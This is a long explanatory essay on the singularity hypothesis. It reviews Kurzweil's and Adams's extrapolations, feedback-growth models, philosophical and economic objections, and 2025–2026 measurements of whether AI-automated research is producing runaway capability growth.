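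The doubling time on the chart also fell, which the simple model from his exchange with More doesn't explain. In a fuller version from 2001, he also assumed that spending on computing grows exponentially. This gives a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the extra acceleration in the model comes from the growth in spending. If spending starts at 1 per cent of the economy and grows by 30 per cent a year while the economy grows by 3 per cent, it will equal the whole economy after about twenty years. The acceleration can continue past that point only if AI makes the economy grow much faster, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

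Even a double exponential never becomes infinite. Kurzweil acknowledges this, and describes the singularity as a stretch of growth so steep that it looks vertical to people with today's brains. Kurzweil's stated assumption is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twentieth century's worth of progress would happen again in about 12.5 years, then in 6.6, then in 4.5. These periods shrink ever more slowly, and their total length has no limit. Some critics miss this. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes Kurzweil to mean that each period is half as long as the one before, starting with 14 years and then seven, which would bring infinite progress by about 2028, and calls the result absurd.

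Kurzweil's dated forecasts have a mixed record. He expected that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. *Halfway to the Singularity*, from the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, finds that even Kurzweil's own data fell short of this by a factor of a hundred. That would be a delay of about seven years if computing power doubles every year, or thirteen if it doubles every two. The size of the shortfall depends partly on which calculations are counted, because he had assumed that neural networks would use simpler ones, at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He did better on software. His forecast that computers would be able to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and then work through the world's literature, was only slightly early.

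### Where the milestones came from

Kurzweil's law covers much more than computers. He traces the same acceleration through the first cells, DNA, the Cambrian explosion, stone tools and the World Wide Web. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he supports the law with charts of "milestones" listed by expert sources. The gaps between these milestones shrink steadily towards the present.

The physicist Theodore Modis recognised the data Kurzweil used because he had collected it himself. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explains that it consisted of fourteen lists from two of his own articles, and that he had not managed to keep the lists independent. One had reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and another contained his own guesses. One came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" ran from the Big Bang to the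 internet with its original dates. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, from Modis's second article.

Better lists might not have helped much. Anyone who picks out the main events of the last 14 billion years will choose a few per billion years at the start and several per century at the end, because we have better records of recent events and care more about them. The gaps between events will therefore shrink towards the present whenever the list is written. Kevin Kelly makes a similar point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, where he calls the singularity an illusion that will always seem about to happen. An exponential curve has no special point where it "takes off", because it looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point along it.

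The choice of curve is just as open. Kurzweil saw an exponential in these dates, and Modis saw an S-curve. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the same series as a hyperbola, which, unlike the other two curves, becomes infinite at a particular date. If the same dates can support steady acceleration, a coming slowdown and a true mathematical singularity, we can't use them to decide which to expect.

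Modis is more convincing as a critic than as a forecaster. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that a cascade of S-curves sits inside a larger one that also levels off. Growth on an S-curve depends on both how much has already happened and how much remains before the ceiling. But as with More's surges, the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. For world population, Modis got a ceiling of about 9 billion people from twentieth-century data and 1,750 billion from data since the time of Christ.

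He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for the time being at 33 per cent of people, but it is now about twice that. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his 2002 article, he reports that an exponential trend would have produced three new milestones by 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. Then, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone as important as the internet and moved the next one to about 2050. By that count, the exponential trend predicted too many milestones and his S-curve too few. Modis (2026) still thinks that complexity may be at its peak and that change may soon begin to slow.

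The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to applying a growth curve from one field to another. His example in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) is devices that let people send signals to a computer directly from the brain. The rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected it to match speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they were ignoring the real limit, the intense concentration needed to send each bit. In 2023, two research teams reported devices that decoded 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. Progress was slower than the enthusiasts expected, but Nordmann was too sure that concentration would limit it. The new devices detect attempts to speak, which take much less effort than spelling. This change of method got around the limit, much as Kurzweil's theory predicts.

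### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal

Henry Adams's work is a strong warning about extrapolation because he started from a good measurement. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) estimated that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he considered accurate enough.

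He then applied the ten-year doubling to things he couldn't measure, such as the forces physicists had recently discovered and the complexity of thought. He concluded that every American who lived into 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. For earlier centuries he tried a rule of squares, while admitting that "any other formula would do as well".

Five years later, Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, used the rule to date future ages. He gave the age of religion 90,000 years and the mechanical age 300, from 1600 to 1900. Since 300 is the square root of 90,000, he kept taking square roots to estimate the lengths of the next two ages. The electric age would last about 17.5 years and an "ethereal" age about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical age lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit in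 about 2025.

Adams used the phrase "a straight line to infinity" for the whole twentieth century, whose value under his rule was 1,296 squared. Fisher and Severini combine the phrase with the 2025 date and say he predicted such a line by then. Adams wrote that at the end of the sequence, thought might either gain control of cosmic forces or settle into a stationary period of indefinite length.

The dates are meaningless in any case, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams worked in years. In months, 300 years is 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the electric age would have lasted five years and ended in 1905. In centuries, it would last until about 2073. The sequence of dates also has no limit. Repeated square roots approach one, so if Adams hadn't stopped at the fourth age, later ages would have settled at about a year each.

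The coal trend failed too. The world mined roughly 0.8 billion tonnes in 1900 and 9 billion in 2024, about twelve times as much. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied output by more than 5,000. Even if each tonne now yields ten times the power, the forecast was still far too high.

Adams had seen that this might happen. He wrote in 1904 that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, "it must reach its limits of growth". His failure doesn't refute Kurzweil, who has a longer and more relevant data series. But both men used measurements of one thing to draw conclusions about another they hadn't measured, and their confidence in those conclusions came from the measurements.

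### What a feedback loop needs

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* treats the singularity as a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence, and a short equation can express that claim:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*k*

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *t* is time and *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *k* measures how strongly capability speeds its own improvement. If *k* is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential. If *k* is greater than 1, growth runs away in the strict sense, and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date.

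Take *c* = 0.1 and *A* = 1 at the start:

| Year | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 18 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

After five years, the exponential and the runaway curve differ by about 8 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Nobody knows *c* in advance, so a forecaster can adjust it to bring the curves even closer together. The difference is obvious by year 15, but the runaway curve becomes infinite only five years later. Growth so far, whether steady or fast, is therefore weak evidence of whether a process will run away.

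A good fit to past data doesn't make a curve a reliable forecast either. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population estimates. Their paper *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, reported a *k* of almost exactly 2 and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now only weeks away, and the population is a little over eight billion and growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

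A real feedback loop drove that curve. More people meant more inventions, which produced more food and so more people. The loop broke in the twentieth century because richer parents chose to have fewer children, which the equation left out. Economists who take runaway growth seriously think AI could restart it. If AI systems can do the inventing, a company can turn its profits directly into more inventors.

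Another difficulty with the equation is that capability has no natural unit. Suppose every doubling of *A* adds ten points to a test score. Exponential growth in *A* then appears as a straight line on a chart of scores, so someone looking at that chart and someone looking at a chart of *A* could agree on every fact but disagree about whether progress is accelerating. True runaway growth would show up on both charts, unless the test has a maximum score.

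### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the feedback argument its most careful statement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He calls a machine at least as intelligent as a person "AI", one more intelligent than any person "AI+", and one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse "AI++". He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
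2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three premises apply only if nothing, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the machines, gets in the way. Their timing is also loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

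The second premise depends on whether people first build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Writing a program or training a network usually qualifies, because developers can improve the program or train a larger network. Having children doesn't, since it gives parents no method for making cleverer ones. The way companies now build AI fits Chalmers's description well.

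The third premise is harder to defend. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent better than its designer could then build one at least 10 per cent better than itself. In support, he points out that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing of importance.

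The Turing example shows that ability matters a great deal when a big discovery is within reach, but not that another discovery of the same size will be within reach of someone slightly cleverer than Turing. The thesis also leaves out time, as Good's argument did. If every generation takes a year, gains of 10 per cent per generation produce ordinary exponential growth, and the process runs away only if the intervals keep shrinking fast enough. Both outcomes are consistent with the three premises, so someone who accepts all of them still needs a further argument to forecast a runaway process.

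Several philosophers and AI researchers replied in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A machine that ran a mediocre chess player's thoughts a million times faster could check far more of them, but they would still be mediocre. The distinction matters because hardware progress could increase speed fairly directly, while the third premise requires machines that are better designers. Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper bound.

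Modis thinks people would hinder runaway growth almost by reflex. He notes in his 2012 chapter that deaths on American roads stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the 1920s to about 1980, however many cars there were, as though society had a level it would tolerate. The rate then fell well below that. He attributed the fall to air travel, but safer cars and seat belts are a more obvious explanation. In either case, a society that reacts only after several years of deaths would be badly placed to stop a process that does most of its growing in its last two years.

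### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for a singularity rests on implausible assumptions about growth. His target is the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
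- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part.
- Physics limits what computers can do.
- Intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it.

Runaway growth would be very surprising given the last hundred years in rich countries, when growth rates hardly changed, but less surprising given the last ten thousand years, when they rose many times over. The objection that runaway growth is an extraordinary claim should lower a reader's starting probability, but it doesn't establish by how much.

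The last objection is well supported, since developers often need ten times the computing power for a modest gain on a test. But because capability has no natural unit, a modest gain in test points might be a large gain in useful work. The loop depends on how much faster the better system does research, which test scores measure only indirectly.

The other three objections concern mechanisms that researchers can study, and they have drawn the most useful replies.

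### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This increase does not necessarily rule out a runaway process.

Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, transistor density doubled about 21 times and doubling it became 18 times harder. On average, each doubling made the next only about 15 per cent harder. If every doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number of capable chip researchers, the added researchers would have much more than made up for the added difficulty.

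Suppose research speed is proportional to the number of researchers, and the effort needed for each further percentage gain is proportional to *A*^*b*. If AI does all the research, and doubling AI's capability is like doubling the number of researchers, then *k* = 2 − *b* in the growth equation, and growth runs away if *b* is less than 1. For chips, *b* is about 0.2, so *k* is about 1.8. For the productivity of the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated that *b* is about 3, which makes *k* negative, so progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research.

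So the same paper supports opposite conclusions, depending on which kind of research AI resembles. The figure for chips also rests on a large assumption. Doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the number of chip designers, and better chips did not do the research that produced their successors.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find, and ask whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. From past progress in fields such as computer vision, they judge that it probably does, though with a lot of uncertainty. This answers the objection directly, and much better than the Turing example does. Its weakness is that the laboratories' supply of chips grew along with their staff during those years, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of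 the progress came from researchers' ideas.

Naam raised a related objection in a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* They discuss a class of mathematical problems for which exponentially more computing produces only roughly linear progress. Naam compares these problems to drug development, where each dollar of research has yielded fewer and fewer new drugs. The comparison with drugs is a good one, because it concerns a real field with more knowledge and better tools than ever. The mathematical problems are weaker evidence, because they are hard when someone wants the best possible answer in every case, and an engineer designing a better AI system needs only a good answer in one case.

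### Waiting for the experiments

Research ideas have to be tested, which in AI usually means training a model on expensive chips and waiting for the result. Suppose a project takes ten months, of which researchers spend six thinking and writing code and four waiting for experiments. However clever the AI became, if it only made the thinking and coding instantaneous, the project would still take four months, making research 2.5 times as fast.

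This objection is strong, but it assumes that the four months are fixed. Better researchers could run smaller experiments, abandon failures earlier and learn more from each result. How much this helps depends on how far thought can substitute for computing power. If it can do so easily, computing power limits progress less as AI improves, but if research needs both in roughly fixed proportions, extra thought soon becomes useless without more chips.

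In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how readily AI companies could replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse. They used data on staff and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. Their second model allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. In that model the two were complements, so a shortage of chips would stop an explosion. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to show which model is right, so they can't settle whether growth would run away or only accelerate temporarily.

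Naam offers corporations as a counterexample to fast take-offs. They are already more capable than any single person and pursue their own growth, yet none has exploded in capability. The comparison shows that superhuman ability is not enough for runaway growth. But a company can't copy its best engineer a thousand times overnight or make her think faster, and the argument for an explosion relies on machines being able to do both.

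### How high the ceiling is

Naam also complains that "singularity" means a division by zero. Dvorsky replies that nobody expects infinity, only very high capability in a short time.

If the runaway curve with *k* = 1.5 slows smoothly as capability approaches 100 times its starting level, it reaches 4 times that level about two months later than it would with no ceiling. It passes 50 times the starting level before year 19, reaches 90 times a little after year 21, and then flattens. People living through it would notice the rapid growth well before the limit. A physical limit therefore refutes a forecast of very rapid change only if it is low as well as certain.

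Modis's method would put the ceiling on growth at less than a hundred times the level at the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth begins to look explosive. He applied this to Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers and got a limit of less than 10^25 calculations per second, whereas Kurzweil's forecast reaches 10^50 and beyond. But Modis also says that an exponential has no knee and that people place it where they like, so there is no fixed level to multiply by a hundred.

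Engineers can estimate the limits better by working from physics. In a 2023 study of today's type of microprocessor, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that its energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold before it reached basic limits. That is between seven and eight more doublings, a large but limited gain. New kinds of hardware might go further, and better software could use the same hardware more efficiently. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level intelligence on very little power. Nobody knows how much further machines could go, and Kurzweil himself expected in 2001 that the limits of matter and energy would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

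### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that cheap computing could make the growth of the whole economy accelerate without limit. The answer depends on how well information and computers can replace the other things that people buy and use.

For example, suppose output needs equal parts of information and everything else, and information becomes 100 times as plentiful while the rest stays the same. If the two are poor substitutes, output might rise by only 98 per cent, and even an infinite amount of information would only double it.[^1] If they are good substitutes, the same change could make output 30 times as large, with no upper limit. A society with free software but no extra houses, nurses or food is in the first situation.

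[^1]: The figures use a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests, using mainly American data from the decades after the Second World War. On the demand side, he checked whether people spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. On the supply side, he checked whether productivity and wage growth were accelerating, whether capital was accumulating faster relative to output, and whether its owners were getting a larger share of income. Most tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but at recent rates they would take about a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity.

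This is good evidence that the economy was not in runaway growth before 2020, but much weaker evidence about what happens next. His data end before language models came into wide use, and for nearly all of the period computers could not do research, so the loop that Good described was not operating. As the table of growth curves shows, a runaway process can also look ordinary for half its life, so a test for acceleration would detect it late.

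### Growth models of 2025 and 2026

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated how much automation had contributed to past American growth, then built a model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates in their model, but slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They attribute the slow pace to "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do. When a product needs many tasks, these limit how much can be produced, however fast the others become.

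Their result depends on people keeping some essential tasks for decades, and on future automation resembling past automation. If AI took over the last of those tasks, nothing in the model would hold growth down. The history they rely on contains no such case, so it can't show how likely that is.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that AI had fully automated research on AI software, then varied how quickly ideas get harder to find and how far the software is from its limits. In about 60 per cent of their simulations, more than three years' worth of progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years' worth did. These percentages reflect Davidson and Houlden's own guesses about the inputs and are not measured frequencies. Still, researchers who take an explosion seriously usually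 get a large but limited burst, which is closer to Max More's surge than to Kurzweil's vertical line.

A later paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), considers several fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research. Together, the two fields can produce runaway growth even if neither could alone. This weakens any objection based on a single bottleneck, though some of the links between fields are slow, such as building factories.

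Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration and Davidson and Houlden's burst are compatible for a while, because one model describes the output of the whole economy and the other describes software inside a few companies that have automated their research. The models differ on whether the resulting systems could then do the remaining work, including the physical work of building chips, power stations and laboratories, or people would still have to do some essential part of it.

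## Do measurements of AI progress show a runaway process?

No published measurement shows a runaway process so far. AI systems began to improve faster in 2024, but that was before they did much AI research, and the pace has looked roughly steady since. The evidence is thinnest for 2026, when companies started handing research to their own AI systems just as the best-known measure of progress reached its upper limit.

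### What would count as runaway growth

A measure that keeps doubling every four months grows eightfold a year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Evidence of runaway growth would be a doubling time that keeps shrinking, say from four months to three and then to two. A single drop is not enough, because a new technique or a burst of spending could cause it.

It also matters why progress is speeding up. AI companies add researchers and chips every year, and if progress speeds up only because they add them faster, it will stop speeding up when the money runs short. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore look for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. While both are growing, this can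 only be inferred.

Public claims often use a looser standard. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading developers believed the singularity had arrived, meaning that machines had begun to speed up their own evolution. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that people also use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some mean any feedback from AI's abilities to better AI, some mean only feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others mean only a process without humans. Computing met the loosest of these standards decades ago, when engineers began using computers to design better chips.

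### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and times them. It then gives an AI system six attempts at each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

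From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's fit to the data since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days. If the doubling time were still shrinking, later estimates should be even shorter, but those from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. The institute used an 80 per cent success rate, and the estimates cover different periods, so they don't show that progress slowed, but the expected further acceleration hasn't appeared.

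Even the doubling time of 89 days is less exact than it looks. METR (2026) had put it at 109 days before changing its set of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models themselves had not changed. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, which lowered some of them by up to 20 per cent. A modest change in the doubling time could easily come from the method of measurement.

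METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the trend for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. This is decent evidence that there was no runaway process in those years. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, partly because AI did little AI research before 2025 and partly because the early part of a runaway curve looks exponential.

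*AI 2027* used a trend with shrinking doubling times. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support for this trend in METR's own measure, but more in an alternative that compares an AI's reliability with people's. The alternative is reasonable, because people fail at long tasks too. But a system that matched people at every task length would have an infinite horizon on such a measure, so a curve that rises to infinity could mean that AI is approaching human reliability, without any explosion beyond it.

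### Why the chart stops at 16 hours

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time. The January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least" 16 hours.

Suppose a horizon depended on twelve tasks of about 16 hours each, and the odds of success halved whenever a task became twice as long. A model that solved seven of the tasks would have a horizon of about 22 hours, which would look ordinary. A model that solved three more would have a horizon of 80 hours, which would look like a sudden explosion.

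The opposite error is to treat each new point on the trend line as strong confirmation of the trend. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, because of the curve METR assumes, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to land on the existing trend. That overstates the case, since a model could still fail to solve the extra task, but it is a good reason not to give each new point much weight.

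The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A runaway process in software could therefore leave much other work almost unchanged at first. But software and machine learning are the abilities that matter most for Good's loop.

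### The Epoch index

Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen steadily, by about 14 to 16 points a year, up to and including the models of September 2026.

Exponential growth can look like a straight line on such an index, but a runaway process should eventually bend the line upwards, which hasn't happened.

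Ordinary growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency seems enough to explain the line. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies the index rises about 15 points when "effective compute" grows tenfold. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute therefore grows 12- to 15-fold a year, which should add 16 to 18 points a year to the index. The efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before AI did much of the research, so no extra growth is left to attribute to AI doing research. This is only a rough check, because outsiders know little about how much computing power companies have used for training since 2024.

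### How much of the research does AI do?

The companies have more direct evidence and have published some of it. All the figures below are self-reported, and most appear in Cunningham and colleagues' paper or in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

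| Measure | Reading | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
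| Share of research compute that runs internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Productivity gain from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers in a METR survey |
| Productivity gain from AI | Roughly 4 times | Anthropic, for Claude Mythos Preview |

If, as in the first row, AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025, it can hardly have caused the speed-up that began in 2024. AI may have written more of the code at other companies, but nobody has reported that it wrote much more. The speed-up more likely came from human work, such as new training methods, together with more computing power.

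More code does not necessarily mean more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The workers' estimates could also be too high, because the developers in the study Stross cited thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The 26 per cent figure is the most striking because it rose so fast. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work when it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. If Claude did that share instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to halve the total time to double the pace. So it isn't surprising that Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

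A share also can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't show runaway growth by itself. But a rising share could still precede runaway growth. If the last tasks left to people are the slow ones, most of the gain in speed will come when AI takes over those tasks, and the pace of progress could look ordinary until then.

Ramez Naam had earlier argued that the singularity was further off than it appeared. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These tasks are a good test because a runaway process should improve AI's performance on them. Chan and colleagues concede that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. But results on one company's tasks could also be flat because the tasks all require the same missing skill, in which case scores might jump once a model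 acquires it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of its curves has started to flatten. This is weak evidence against a stall, since an S-shaped curve barely flattens in its first half.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

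1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which makes it 1.
2. The effect of capability on research is how much more productive AI research becomes when the best model gains one point on the Epoch index.
3. The effect of algorithms on capability is how many points the index gains when algorithms improve. They put it at 6.5, using natural logarithms, which is the same as 15 points for a tenfold improvement.

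If the product is more than 1, each round of progress speeds up the next without outside help. For that to happen, every extra index point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Estimates based on engineers' reports put the real gain since the launch of coding agents at around 9 per cent.

The product is therefore about 0.6, below the threshold Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear fission. One improvement made by people would still lead to about two and a half improvements in total, counting itself, before the effect died out.

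This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, once every stage of development is included. At that rate, the required gain falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute for coding agents suggests, and that would raise the required gain. The 9 per cent figure also depends on self-reported productivity. Spread over 15 index points, a fourfold gain in productivity is about 10 per cent a point, but a twofold gain is only about 5 per cent.

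Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then fade. For example, training a model might require two processes that each take half of the computing power. If AI made the first need almost no computing power, the total would fall by almost half, but progress would then stall unless AI could also improve the second.

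Something like this is quite plausible, because AI is better at some parts of research than at others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that agents will do well where they can test ideas cheaply, as in writing prompts or improving the software around a model. They may do worse at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, where finding out whether an idea works at full scale is expensive. Still, two of the economics paper's co-authors wrote in METR's note that the evidence for any such brake was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

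### After full automation

Chan and colleagues mainly consider what would happen if AI could do all the research. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues set a higher bar, reserving the term for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date. A large burst of progress that later slowed down would meet only the first definition.

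Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's systems. It covers only labour, and all those researchers would have to share one company's chips for their experiments.

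Whether such a workforce could outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas depends on the return to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. They use estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9, which on average corresponds to a *k* of about 1.4 in the growth equation.

At that value, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. A runaway process would produce this pattern, but neither METR's horizons nor the Epoch index shows it yet.

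If the same sum continued without limit, capability would become infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and that *r* must eventually fall below 1. No one knows how much progress would happen before then.

The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, where progress would slow down. As with Eth and Davidson's estimate, the supply of chips was growing at the same time, which could make the estimates too high for an explosion that relied on software alone. They could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after pre-training.

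The time each cycle of improvement takes may also limit growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't head for infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero, though it could still be faster than exponential without this. Frontier training runs can now take three months or more. Developers might shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model instead of training a new one from the start, but nobody knows how far that can go.

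Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but say that newer systems are probably getting close. Their paper is therefore consistent with the measurements, and its urgency comes mostly from forecasts. They cite tentative extrapolations that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Steady exponential growth could be enough to bring AI to the point where the loop might start. A horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026, doubling every four months, would reach about 1,500 hours by mid-2028, or roughly nine months of full-time work. However, success on METR's tidy tasks might not carry over to real research. Some forecasters expect an explosion sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion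 Will Happen in 2027 After All".

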